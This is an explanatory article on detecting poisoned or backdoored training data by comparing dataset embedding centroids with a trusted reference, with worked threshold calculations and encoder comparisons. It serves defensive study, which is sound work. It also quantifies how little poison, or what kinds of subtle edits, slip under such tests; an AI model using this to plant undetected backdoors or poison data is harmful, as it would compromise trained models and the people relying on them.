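# Detecting poisoned or altered training data by comparing its embeddings with a trusted reference

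## Altered training data and the idea of a trusted reference

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can alter the data can change how the model behaves. One way to check a dataset for tampering is to convert each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the average embedding with that of a dataset the checker already trusts. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the dataset has probably changed. The check takes little computation, and a developer can run it before training anything on the data. But averaging discards most of the information in the embeddings, and datasets also change for reasons other than attacks. Researchers have mostly used the comparison as one component of a larger detector or as a baseline for evaluating other methods.

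### How training data reaches a model

Developers of large models get most of their data from other people. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets shared on GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and private collections, pages fetched by the company's own crawler, chats that users agreed to share, text generated by other models, and physical texts. The total is more than ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, and more than a billion images, which is too much for anyone to read through.

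*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways outsiders can add material to a training dataset. They can put it on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. People also share datasets, and Hugging Face alone hosted more than 100,000 public ones when *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so what a developer downloads depends on who controls those pages at the time, which split-view poisoning exploits.

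Training data is cleaned after it is collected. Anthropic (2026) mentions deduplication and classification among its filtering steps. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, warns that such steps can remove surface irregularities that would have revealed tampering. Cleaning also complicates later comparison, because a reference taken before cleaning will differ from a dataset taken after it even if nobody has tampered with either.

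The later stages of training a language model use much smaller datasets, such as example questions with answers to imitate, or human ratings of the model's replies. Hershkovitz considers these easier to influence. At least in an average, each item in a small dataset counts for more, so the same alteration has a larger effect.

### Poisoning and its vocabulary

Poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or relabelling training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Hershkovitz gives an example of each. Fabricated log entries added to the training data of a network monitor can teach it to treat certain intrusions as harmless. Subtle changes to an insider's photographs, with the name left correct, can distort what a face-recognition system learns about that person. If an attacker relabels pictures of enemy vehicles as civilian trucks without changing the pictures, a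 drone's recognition system will under-report threats. An attacker could also delete items, but Fendley and colleagues call this kind of poisoning understudied, since almost all published attacks on language models insert or substitute text.

Poisoning is defined partly by intent. An annotator who labels a tank as a truck by mistake produces the same record as a saboteur who does it deliberately, and no measurement of that record alone can distinguish the two cases.

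The poison rate is the share of a dataset's items that are poisoned. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, repeats an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Rates and counts can give very different impressions of the same attack. A thousand poisoned pages make up 10% of a dataset of ten thousand pages, but less than one in two million of the pages in a large monthly web crawl. How far poisoned items shift an average, such as a dataset's mean embedding, depends on their rate rather than their count.

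Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developers will usually notice when they measure accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The standard example is BadNets, from 2017, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In BadNets, an image classifier learned to associate a small patch with one class, and afterwards put any image bearing the patch into that class. In one demonstration, the images were of stop signs and the triggers were stickers. Such a model performs normally on images without the trigger and so passes an ordinary accuracy test, which is a good reason to examine the data as well as the model.

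In BadNets the poisoned images also had wrong labels, which a person looking through the dataset might spot. In a clean-label attack, each altered item keeps a label that looks correct to a person. A slightly modified picture of a dog, for instance, still looks like a dog and is still labelled "dog". NIST considers this a realistic threat when the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned items than backdoors with false labels, which helps a defender who monitors the average embedding.

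### Encoder, embedding and centroid

Images and texts must be converted to numbers before they can be usefully averaged. An encoder is a model that converts each item into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the item's embedding. A good encoder gives similar items nearby embeddings, so the distance between embeddings roughly tracks difference in content. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) compared the embeddings of a normal and a poisoned image dataset, produced with ImageBind, a ready-made encoder with 1.2 billion parameters. It compared whole distributions of embeddings, so its results give little indication of how well averages alone would have worked.

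The centroid is the average of the embeddings of a dataset. A class centroid is the average over the items that share one label.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a dataset holds two cat images with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two dog images with embeddings (5, 1) and (5, 3). The first coordinates add up to 12 and the second to 8, so dividing by four gives a centroid of (3, 2). If someone replaces the dog at (5, 3) with an image whose embedding is (9, 3), the first coordinates add up to 16 and the centroid moves to (4, 2).

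The replaced item's embedding moved by 4 and the centroid moved by 1, because there are four items. Replacing one of *n* items moves the centroid by the change in that item's embedding divided by *n*, so the same replacement in a dataset of four thousand images would have moved it by 0.001.

Other alterations to the same four images have other effects:

| Dataset | Centroid of all items | Cat centroid | Dog centroid |
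|---|---|---|---|
| Original four images | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Dog at (5, 3) replaced by an image at (9, 3), still labelled "dog" | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (7, 2) |
| New image at (8, 2) added, labelled "dog" | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Dog at (5, 3) relabelled "cat" | (3, 2) | (2.33, 2.33) | (5, 1) |

Relabelling moves the class centroids but not the overall centroid, because the encoder takes only the image as input and a false label cannot change an embedding. A defender who computes a single average for the whole dataset will therefore miss every attack that only changes labels, however high the poison rate. The replacement and the addition produce the same overall centroid, so a defender cannot tell from its position which of the two happened.

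### What can serve as a trusted reference

A trusted reference is data, or statistics computed from data, that the defender believes no one has tampered with. People use the phrase for at least three different things, and what it means for training data to differ from the reference depends on which one they are using.

The strictest trusted reference is an exact copy of the dataset. The same encoder with the same settings should give both copies the same centroid, or average embedding, apart from rounding. A larger gap means that at least one item differs, but a damaged download, a dead link that now returns an error page, or a batch of resized images would cause one without any malice. Matching centroids do not prove that the copies are identical, because changes can cancel out in an average. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, is a far better test of whether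 the copies are identical, but embeddings can give some idea of how much the content has changed. If someone poisoned the data before the defender made the copy, both versions will contain the poison and their embeddings will match.

A clean sample from the same source is a looser reference. Somebody has checked a limited number of items, and the defender compares the unchecked bulk with them. The two sets contain different items, so their centroids will differ even when no data has been altered. In the toy dataset, a sample of the cat at (1, 1) and the dog at (5, 1) has its centroid at (3, 1), one unit from the centroid of all four images. The defender therefore needs a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, to judge whether the gap is larger than sampling would produce. A larger gap may still come from a poor sample, such as one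 that a colleague checked in summer for a dataset that spans the year. The test may also miss poisoned items if there are too few to stand out from the noise.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a small verified set of both poisoned and clean images. It estimates the probability that a new image is poisoned as the share of poisoned images in that set, with images more similar to the new one counting more. The method doesn't use a centroid, but its reference set is harder to build because someone must already have found examples of the poison.

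The remaining kind of trusted reference is an earlier version of a dataset that keeps changing. For web crawls, this is often the best reference available because, as the NSA guidance points out, they have no original curated view that anyone could have hashed. However, the versions should differ even without tampering. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion, about a third, came from addresses the organisation had never visited before. The July archive in Common Crawl's list of releases also held 2.14 billion pages, so comparing the totals would not reveal this turnover.

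The difference between two such versions combines the effects of any attack with drift, which is change in a data source over time that nobody intended as an attack. The malicious edit may even be in the reference. Hershkovitz notes that a periodic snapshot of Wikipedia preserves a malicious edit after editors have corrected the live page. A defender who uses that snapshot as the reference will detect the correction as a change. People often trust an earlier version only because nobody has yet found anything wrong with it.

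### Has it changed, is it an attack, and which items did it?

These questions are easy to confuse because an alarm seems to settle them all at once. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of how to detect shifts in data, separates three similar questions: whether a shift has occurred, which samples are most typical of it, and whether it is harmful.

A centroid comparison directly addresses only the statistical question of whether a dataset has changed. A gap well beyond chance is evidence that it has, but finding no such gap is only weak evidence that it has not. Rabanser and colleagues point out that any method which compresses data to fewer dimensions maps many different inputs to the same output, so one can easily construct a shift that leaves the compressed data unchanged. They thought such shifts very unlikely to arise by accident, but did not offer their tests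 as a defence against worst-case attackers, who may look for them deliberately.

Whether the change is an attack depends on intent, which a defender must judge mostly from evidence outside the embeddings, such as who had access to the files, when the change appeared and where the new items came from. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues proposed having someone correctly label the samples most typical of it and measuring the existing model's accuracy on them. That accuracy can be very low even when the drift is innocent.

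The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to check first, but it isn't enough to determine the cause. The same document lists a data feed switching from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change is abrupt. An attacker can also add poisoned data gradually over months.

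Someone who wants to repair a dataset rather than discard it most needs to know which items are responsible for a shift. The direction and length of a centroid's shift don't identify them. Most of the tests in *Failing Loudly* have the same limit, because they compare whole distributions and cannot determine whether any single sample belongs. To find samples typical of the new data, Rabanser and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish old data from new, then looked at the items it most confidently classified as new. In a crawl where a third of the addresses are new, those items could easily be ordinary pages about recent events.

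## Comparing two centroids, step by step

To compare two centroids, a defender runs the trusted reference and the dataset being checked through the same encoder and averages each set of embeddings. The defender then measures the distance between the two averages and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes the most thought, because two clean samples from the same source almost never have exactly the same average.

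### Embedding both datasets the same way

Both datasets must be prepared the same way, such as by resizing and cropping images or truncating long texts, and embedded with the same version of the same encoder. Two programs can shrink the same photograph slightly differently, and if this shifts all the embeddings in a similar direction, averaging will not remove the shift. Embeddings saved from an older version of the encoder can't serve as a reference for embeddings from a newer one, so the defender has to keep either the reference items or a copy of the older encoder.

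An encoder trained on neither dataset is also safer. One trained on the reference may embed items it has seen differently from new ones, which would move the centroids apart even without tampering. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their encoders on one part of the data and comparing two other parts.

If embedding billions of items is impractical, a defender can embed a random sample instead. The poison rate in the sample will be close to the rate in the whole dataset.

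### Three ways to measure the gap

The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the centroids. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions. The Mahalanobis distance rescales the difference between the centroids by how much individual items vary in each direction, so a shift counts for more in a direction where the items vary little.

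The toy dataset of two cats and two dogs has its centroid at (3, 2). Its items have a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second.

| Centroid moves from (3, 2) to | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 0.019 | 1 |
| (6, 4) | 3.6 | 0 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the weakness of cosine distance, which is zero whenever the centroid moves directly towards or away from the origin. It is also easy to set a poor threshold. The cosine similarity between centroids of large datasets is nearly always above 0.999, so a cutoff that seems strict, such as 0.99, can let through a lot of poisoned data.

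Statisticians usually use the Mahalanobis distance in the form of Hotelling's T-squared, the squared distance between the two centroids multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of items in the two datasets. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) describes it as the Euclidean length of the gap after a transformation that removes the correlations between coordinates. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) explains that a rescaled T-squared follows the F distribution if the embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance in both datasets. The defender can then look up a threshold instead of simulating one.

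T-squared is difficult to use here because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, that table has 295,296 separate entries to estimate. If the two datasets together have fewer than about 770 items, the inverse does not exist. With somewhat more data, the estimate is still poor and the test loses power. Chen and Qin (2010) explain this problem in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* and recommend dropping the inverse and using the plain Euclidean distance.

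For two datasets of 100,000 items each, estimating the covariance is not a serious problem, and the Mahalanobis distance can be far more sensitive than the Euclidean distance. Suppose the centroid shifts by 0.002 in some direction. If individual items have a standard deviation of 0.2 in that direction, the shift is about 2 times what chance would typically produce. If their standard deviation is 0.01, it is about 45 times. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases. But the Mahalanobis distance is also more sensitive to harmless differences in preparation in directions where the items hardly vary, so it is likely to raise more false alarms.

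A compromise is to divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation before taking the Euclidean distance. This needs 768 estimates rather than 295,296. Feng points out that the results of plain Euclidean tests change if someone rescales a single coordinate, and the division also removes this weakness.

### How far poison moves the average

Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction *e* of a dataset's items. The untouched items contribute the same amount to the average as before, so the centroid moves by

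shift = *e* × (mean of the inserted items − mean of the replaced items).

If the attacker adds items without removing any, the same formula holds, but *e* is the poison rate of the enlarged dataset, and the old centroid takes the place of the mean of the replaced items. In the toy dataset, the dog added at (8, 2) was one of five items and was 5 units from the old centroid, so the centroid moved by 1/5 × 5 = 1 unit. If the attacker deletes a fraction *e* of the items, the centroid moves away from the mean of the deleted items by *e*/(1 − *e*) times the distance between that mean and the old centroid.

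The formula uses only the mean of the inserted items. If a thousand varied texts are scattered around the centroid, their effects on it largely cancel out, but a thousand near-copies of one text all shift it in the same direction.

The shift is proportional to the poison rate, so its square, which most tests use, is proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the poison rate therefore cuts the squared shift to a quarter. In an experiment that fits this pattern, Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023, *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are*) moved a group of 10% of 300 simulated points further and further out and recorded how several distances responded. The Fréchet distance, which combines the gap between the means with the difference between the covariances, rose much more slowly at first than distances based on nearest neighbours. They did not test the gap between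 means separately, but its square would also rise slowly at first, since moving a tenth of the points by some distance moves the mean by only a tenth of that distance.

A defender can measure how a distance responds to contamination by mixing foreign items into real data at known rates. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) did this with pairs of text collections, such as banking queries and requests to a general-purpose assistant, to find out which distances rise steadily as the mixture changes. The Fréchet distance did fairly well, though not as well as MAUVE, a newer measure designed for comparing human and machine text. For a centroid, the formula already shows that the expected shift grows linearly with the share of foreign items. The experiment would tell the defender the slope, which is how far a particular kind of foreign item is from the rest of the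 data.

### How far chance moves it

Suppose nobody has tampered with the data, and the reference and the new dataset are independent samples from the same source. Let *S* be the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Its trace, tr(*S*), is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, which equals the average squared distance of an item from the centroid.

The mean of *n* independent items varies around the true mean with covariance *S*/*n*, so its expected squared distance from the true mean is tr(*S*)/*n*. For the other sample it is tr(*S*)/*m*. The two errors are independent, so neither tends to offset or reinforce the other, and the expected squared distance between the centroids is their sum:

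expected squared distance = tr(*S*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

A threshold also depends on how much this squared distance varies from one pair of samples to the next. With many items, the gap between the centroids is close to normally distributed. Its squared length is then a sum over independent directions, each contributing its variance times the square of a standard normal variable. The square of a standard normal variable has a variance of 2, so

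standard deviation of the squared distance ≈ √(2 tr(*S*²)) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

Here tr(*S*²) is the sum of the squared variances over those directions. For a given total variance, this sum is larger when a few directions account for most of the variance. *Two-sample Behrens–Fisher problems for high-dimensional data* (Wang, 2026) gives both results in a form that allows the two datasets to have different covariances.

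The first formula implies that the raw squared distance is above zero on average, even for clean data. Chen and Qin correct for this by writing the squared distance as a sum of products between pairs of items and leaving out the products of items with themselves, which cause the excess. The corrected statistic averages zero when the true means are equal and can be slightly negative.

### An example with 100,000 items

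Suppose a defender has a trusted sample of 100,000 items and wants to check another 100,000 from the same source. The encoder produces embeddings of length 1, and tr(*S*) is 0.7, so a typical item is about 0.84 from the centroid. The effective dimension, (tr *S*)²/tr(*S*²), is 100, the same as if the embeddings varied equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others. It is usually smaller than the number of coordinates. These values are illustrative, and a defender would estimate tr(*S*) and the effective dimension from the trusted sample.

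They give a tr(*S*²) of 0.0049, and 1/*n* + 1/*m* is 0.00002. The expected squared distance between the centroids of two clean samples is then 14 millionths, with a standard deviation of about 2 millionths. A threshold three standard deviations above the expected value is about 20 millionths, or a distance of 0.0045.

Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction *e* of the new items with ones whose mean is 0.8 from the mean of those they replace. The replacements don't have to look strange, since a typical item is 0.84 from the centroid and near-copies of one ordinary item would therefore be about that far away. The poison adds (0.8*e*)² to the expected squared distance, and the total reaches the threshold when (0.8*e*)² is about 6 millionths, which happens at a poison rate of 0.3%, or roughly 300 items.

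At that rate, the poison moves the centroid by only 0.0024, less than the gap of 0.0037 that chance alone typically produces between the two centroids. The test can still detect the poison because the length of this chance gap is quite predictable in 100 dimensions. The gap's direction is random and usually almost at right angles to the shift caused by the poison, so the squared lengths of the gap and the shift roughly add.

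If the squared distance just reaches the threshold on average, the defender catches the attack only about half the time. Wang points out that once the means differ, the shift also interacts with the noise and makes the squared distance more variable. If the embeddings vary equally in 100 directions and the poison shifts the mean along one of them, this interaction raises the standard deviation in this example by about a third. The attack would have to involve about 420 items for the defender to catch it 95% of the time.

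Cosine distance would detect poisoning poorly here with a badly chosen threshold. If the shift were at right angles to the centroid, the cosine similarity would not fall below 0.99 until the poison rate was nearly 10%.

The next table gives the poison rate at which the expected squared distance reaches the three-standard-deviation threshold, with the number of poisoned items in brackets. Both datasets have the size shown in the first column.

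| Items in each dataset | Poison 0.8 away | Poison 0.4 away | Poison 0.2 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% (30) | 6.1% (61) | 12% (122) |
| 10,000 | 0.96% (96) | 1.9% (193) | 3.9% (385) |
| 100,000 | 0.30% (305) | 0.61% (609) | 1.2% (1,219) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10% (963) | 0.19% (1,927) | 0.39% (3,853) |

Halving the poison's distance doubles the rate needed to detect it. With a hundred times more data, the smallest detectable rate falls by a factor of ten, but the smallest detectable number of poisoned items rises by the same factor. A fixed number of poisoned items therefore becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. If the new 100,000 items were a random sample from a crawl of two billion pages, a rate of 0.3% would mean about six million poisoned pages in the crawl.

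The effective dimension matters less. With the same total variance concentrated in about 10 directions instead of 100, the 300 items become about 540.

A small reference weakens detection much more. The noise depends on 1/*n* + 1/*m*, so the smaller dataset contributes most of it. With 1,000 trusted items and 100,000 new ones, the lowest detectable rate rises from 0.3% to about 2.2%, and checking more of the new data would hardly lower it. The reference is usually the smaller dataset because somebody has to vouch for every item in it.

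These figures also assume poison that is easy to distinguish from clean data. Rabanser and colleagues altered two standard image datasets in various ways, including rotating images, adding noise and removing images from one class. When 10% of the images were affected, their best method for testing each coordinate separately detected the change 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Their tests compared whole distributions rather than centroids, so these rates are not directly comparable with the table. Still, treating the 0.8 column as typical would be optimistic, because many of their alterations were slight and probably moved the embeddings much less than that.

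### Setting the threshold by shuffling

A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is convenient, but it produces more false alarms than it would for a normal distribution, because the squared distance has a longer upper tail. A normally distributed value would exceed the threshold about once in 740 clean comparisons. If the embeddings vary equally in 100 directions, the squared distance exceeds it about once in 290, and more often if a few directions dominate.

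A permutation test avoids the formula. The defender pools all the embeddings, randomly picks *n* of them to stand in for the reference, and treats the rest as the new dataset. The distance between the centroids of these two groups is one example of a distance that chance alone could produce. The defender repeats this many times, say 999, and counts how many of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one. In the example, 999 shuffles take tens of billions of additions, which is usually much less work than computing the embeddings.

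*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) explains why this works, though it studies a different distance that is also too large on average. If both datasets come from the same source, every way of assigning the labels "reference" and "new" to the pooled items was equally likely. The real distance is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the distances computed with shuffled labels. This holds for any sample size and does not require a normal distribution.

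*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) corrects a common mistake in the last step. If *b* of *B* shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, it recommends reporting (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1) as the p-value, the probability of a gap this large by chance. This amounts to counting the real assignment as one of the possible ones. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then 0.001. The common mistake is to report *b*/*B*, which understates the p-value and can make it exactly zero. The difference hardly matters if the defender runs one test, but in the paper's example of 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each, *b*/*B* gives about 30 p-values of zero even when no real difference exists.

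Shuffling assumes that the items are interchangeable, and in web data they often aren't. Suppose each dataset of 100,000 pages consists of 10,000 websites with ten nearly identical pages each. Its centroid then varies about as much as that of 10,000 independent items, so the expected squared distance is ten times larger, at 140 millionths. Shuffling individual pages would break up the websites and give a threshold near 20 millionths, so nearly every clean comparison would raise an alarm. For grouped data, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends shuffles that preserve the grouping, so here the defender would move whole websites between the two datasets.

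A permutation test also takes as its null hypothesis that the two datasets have the same distribution, while the defender may only want to know whether they have the same mean. If the new data has the same centroid but is more spread out, the test's false alarm rate for a difference in means may be wrong. Wang's paper is about tests that avoid this problem. It is a minor flaw for someone looking for tampering, since a change in spread is also worth knowing about.

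### When the reference is an exact copy

The discussion of noise so far assumed that the two datasets contain different items. If the reference is an exact copy of the data before it was altered, the untouched items cancel out when we subtract the centroids, leaving only the shift from the formula and a little numerical error.

This makes the comparison far more sensitive. Changing one item in 100,000 by 0.8 moves the centroid by 0.000008. That is less than 1/400 of the typical gap between independent samples, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve it if the program sums the embeddings carefully. The defender can find a suitable tolerance by embedding the reference twice on the machines that will do the real comparison and measuring the distance between the two centroids.

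But a defender who has both copies doesn't need to average. Matching the items by file name or address and comparing each embedding with its counterpart would show a change of 0.8 in one item and almost none in the other 99,999. This identifies the altered item, and changes in different items can't cancel out. Items without a counterpart are additions or deletions. Hashes would find the altered items with less computation, but embeddings can rank them by how much they changed, because the embedding of a recompressed photograph will normally move much less than that of one replaced with a different picture.

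Successive versions of a dataset often overlap only partly. If two versions of equal size share 90% of their items, the expected squared distance between their centroids is a tenth of what it would be for independent samples. A permutation test that ignores the overlap treats the shared items as independent draws, which sets the threshold much too high, so the test can miss poison that should be easy to find. It is better to compare the shared items one by one and run the two-sample test only on the rest.

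### One centroid per class

If the items have labels, the defender can compare each class centroid with its counterpart in the reference. This is more sensitive than comparing the overall centroids if the attacker concentrates on one class, as backdoor attackers often do.

Suppose the 100,000 items in the example fall into 100 classes of 1,000. Three hundred poisoned items, all with the same label, make up 0.3% of the dataset but 30% of their class, so they move the class centroid 100 times further than the overall one. Because it averages fewer items, the class centroid is also noisier, but only by a factor of ten. According to the table, about 30 items are enough to reach the threshold in a class of 1,000, compared with 305 for the whole dataset. The advantage is probably larger in practice, since items within a class usually vary less than items across the whole dataset. If tr(*S*) within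 the class were 0.4 instead of 0.7, about 23 items would be enough.

Class centroids work less well when the poison is spread evenly across classes. Three hundred poisoned items over 100 classes are three per class, too few for any class test to detect. The global centroid might still reveal them if they all shift it in the same direction. Computing both takes almost no extra work, and the defender needs the class centroids anyway to catch changed labels.

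Small differences within a class are not always signs of an attack. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split randomly into training and test sets. They compared the average image of a 6 in each set, and the training sixes leaned slightly to the right. A test on the pixels put the probability of such a difference arising by chance below one in a billion, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

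Comparing class centroids requires many tests, and each can raise a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of one in 290 per class, 100 clean classes would produce at least one alarm in about 29% of checks. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. In the example, it raises the threshold for each class from 3 to about 4.7 standard deviations, and the number of poisoned items needed for detection in one class from 30 to 38. This increase is small compared with the roughly tenfold gain from using class centroids. The correction also means that permutation tests need more shuffles. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% across 1,000 classes, each p-value must be able to fall to 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 shuffles per class.

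The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged classes, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The defender sorts the p-values of *K* classes from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/*K*, and flags that class and all those before it. This helps when several classes are poisoned, but if only one is, the procedure is usually about as demanding as Bonferroni.

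Dividing a dataset by source instead of by class can concentrate the poison even more. Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *FedEDAuth* for 50 simulated organisations that jointly trained a detector of counterfeit computer chips without sharing their images. Each organisation ran its images through the same fixed encoder and sent the embeddings to a server, which compared them with a trusted set. Five of the organisations had added faint scratches to all their images, so the poison rate was 100% within each of those five but 4.46% across the whole dataset.

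Lodge and colleagues measured the average Euclidean distance between an organisation's class centroids and the trusted ones. They also measured the share of outlying embeddings, judged by Mahalanobis distance, and searched for compact clusters of unusual items. A weighted combination of these three measures ranked all five poisoned organisations as the most suspicious in every trial. When only half of each poisoned organisation's images carried scratches, one of the five became hard to tell from the honest organisations. The share of outliers had the largest weight, and they did not report how well the centroid distance would have worked by itself.

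Tests that compare many sources with the same trusted set are not independent. If the trusted sample happens to be slightly unusual, every honest contributor will look slightly unusual. Comparing each contributor with a separate part of the sample restores independence, but dividing 10,000 trusted items among 50 contributors leaves 200 each, and the smaller dataset in a comparison contributes most of the noise. In *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) developed a test that can reuse the whole reference for every group and still meet the conditions of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It gives each item a score and compares a quantile of the scores, such as the median, rather than the mean embedding. A defender could use each item's distance from a fixed point as the score, provided the point was chosen without looking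 at the data under test.

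## Which embedding and which test: what the mean leaves out

A centroid comparison can miss an alteration if the encoder gives the altered items almost the same embeddings as before, or if the embeddings change but their average doesn't. The defender can choose a more sensitive encoder, a test that compares more than the average, or both, but no test can recover a difference that the encoder has discarded.

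### Text encoders and small changes of meaning

Text encoders mostly learn to place texts on similar subjects near each other, but an attacker may need to change only one word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a software check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and flags the rewrite if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. The check flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite turned an order to withhold a study drug into an order to administer it, and it scored 0.96. Fifteen rewrites that kept the meaning scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well.

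The effect of such an edit on a centroid depends on how far it moves the embedding. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of *c* corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2*c*), so a similarity of 0.96 is a distance of 0.28. In the earlier example of two datasets of 100,000 items, an attacker could edit about 0.9% of the items this much before the squared distance between the centroids reached the threshold, compared with 0.3% for poison 0.8 away. For edits with a similarity of 0.9997, the figure is about 10%. Both calculations assume that every edit moves the embedding in the same direction, which is the best case for the defender.

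Edits of the same kind may come fairly close to this. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how the word "not" affects the text encoder of an image-text matching model. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved the embedding by 31% of its length, and the movements for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. Averaging many movements preserves about 79% of their length (the square root of 0.62), so negating a fraction *e* of these phrases would move the centroid by about 0.24*e*. In the same example, the test would reach its threshold when about 1% of the phrases were negated. These phrases were very short, though, and one "not" in a long document would probably move its embedding much less.

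Changed numbers seem to be harder to detect. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number, and checked whether the question's embedding was closer to that of the correct answer. Average accuracy across 13 text encoders was 54%, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that a before-and-after comparison would miss a changed number, because the two answers' embeddings can differ clearly even when the correct one isn't closer to the question. Frias provides more direct evidence. In 84% of comparisons in one set of texts and 93% in another, a rewrite with a changed quantity scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

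These results depend partly on how the researchers chose their examples. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words, so a measure of shared wording will rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations rated the reversal less similar than the paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. The configuration in the software check was close to chance. The comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, but it suggests that the choice of encoder matters a lot. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that the kind of edit also matters. Encoders made errors in 29% of cases when a statement was reversed, and in about 9% when a word was replaced with a more general one.

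To estimate how far poisoning would shift the centroid, a defender can apply the kind of edit they worry about most to a few hundred trusted items, embed each item before and after the edit, and average the changes in the embeddings. The length of that average vector, multiplied by an assumed poison rate, is the expected size of the shift.

### Image encoders and fine detail

Image encoders also differ in how much detail they keep. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) trained an image generator on the features of each. Less blurred inputs led to better generated images with DINOv2 features, but the improvement with CLIP features was not significant. CLIP therefore seems to encode similar information for blurred and sharp versions of a scene. Captions rarely mention a faint pattern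 or a small sticker, so CLIP's training did little to make it represent such details.

DINO encoders are probably better for finding such changes. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) tested sixteen of them, without further training, on images with local edits. The most useful layer was always 80% to 94% of the way through the network, so a defender who uses features from a late layer may still detect the edit. But locating an edit requires separate features for different parts of the image, and a single embedding of the whole image may dilute a change to a small part of it.

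Clean-label poisoning often consists of faint changes spread over a whole image. To detect them, *SAGE*, the method that uses verified examples of both poisoned and clean images, trained its own encoder. Ready-made classifiers learn features that a simple linear rule can separate, which doesn't guarantee that distances between embeddings are meaningful. SAGE's encoder instead learned to give images with the same label a high cosine similarity. It was trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and not on the datasets under attack. In tests on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images for each of three attacks that use no trigger. The embeddings evidently retained the faint changes, but SAGE had verified poisoned images to compare with, and the results don't show how far the centroids moved.

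Some poisoned data contains little unusual content for an encoder to represent. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the trigger was an ordinary word, and the CLIP cosine distances for clean and poisoned items largely overlapped.

The encoder may also contain a backdoor, since developers train encoders on web data too. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested its defence with a backdoored copy of CLIP. The defence still removed the backdoor from the final model, even when CLIP's backdoor had the same trigger and target class, though accuracy fell slightly. It relied on how uncertain the models' predictions were, so comparing embeddings might not be as robust.

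### Features from a model trained on the suspect data

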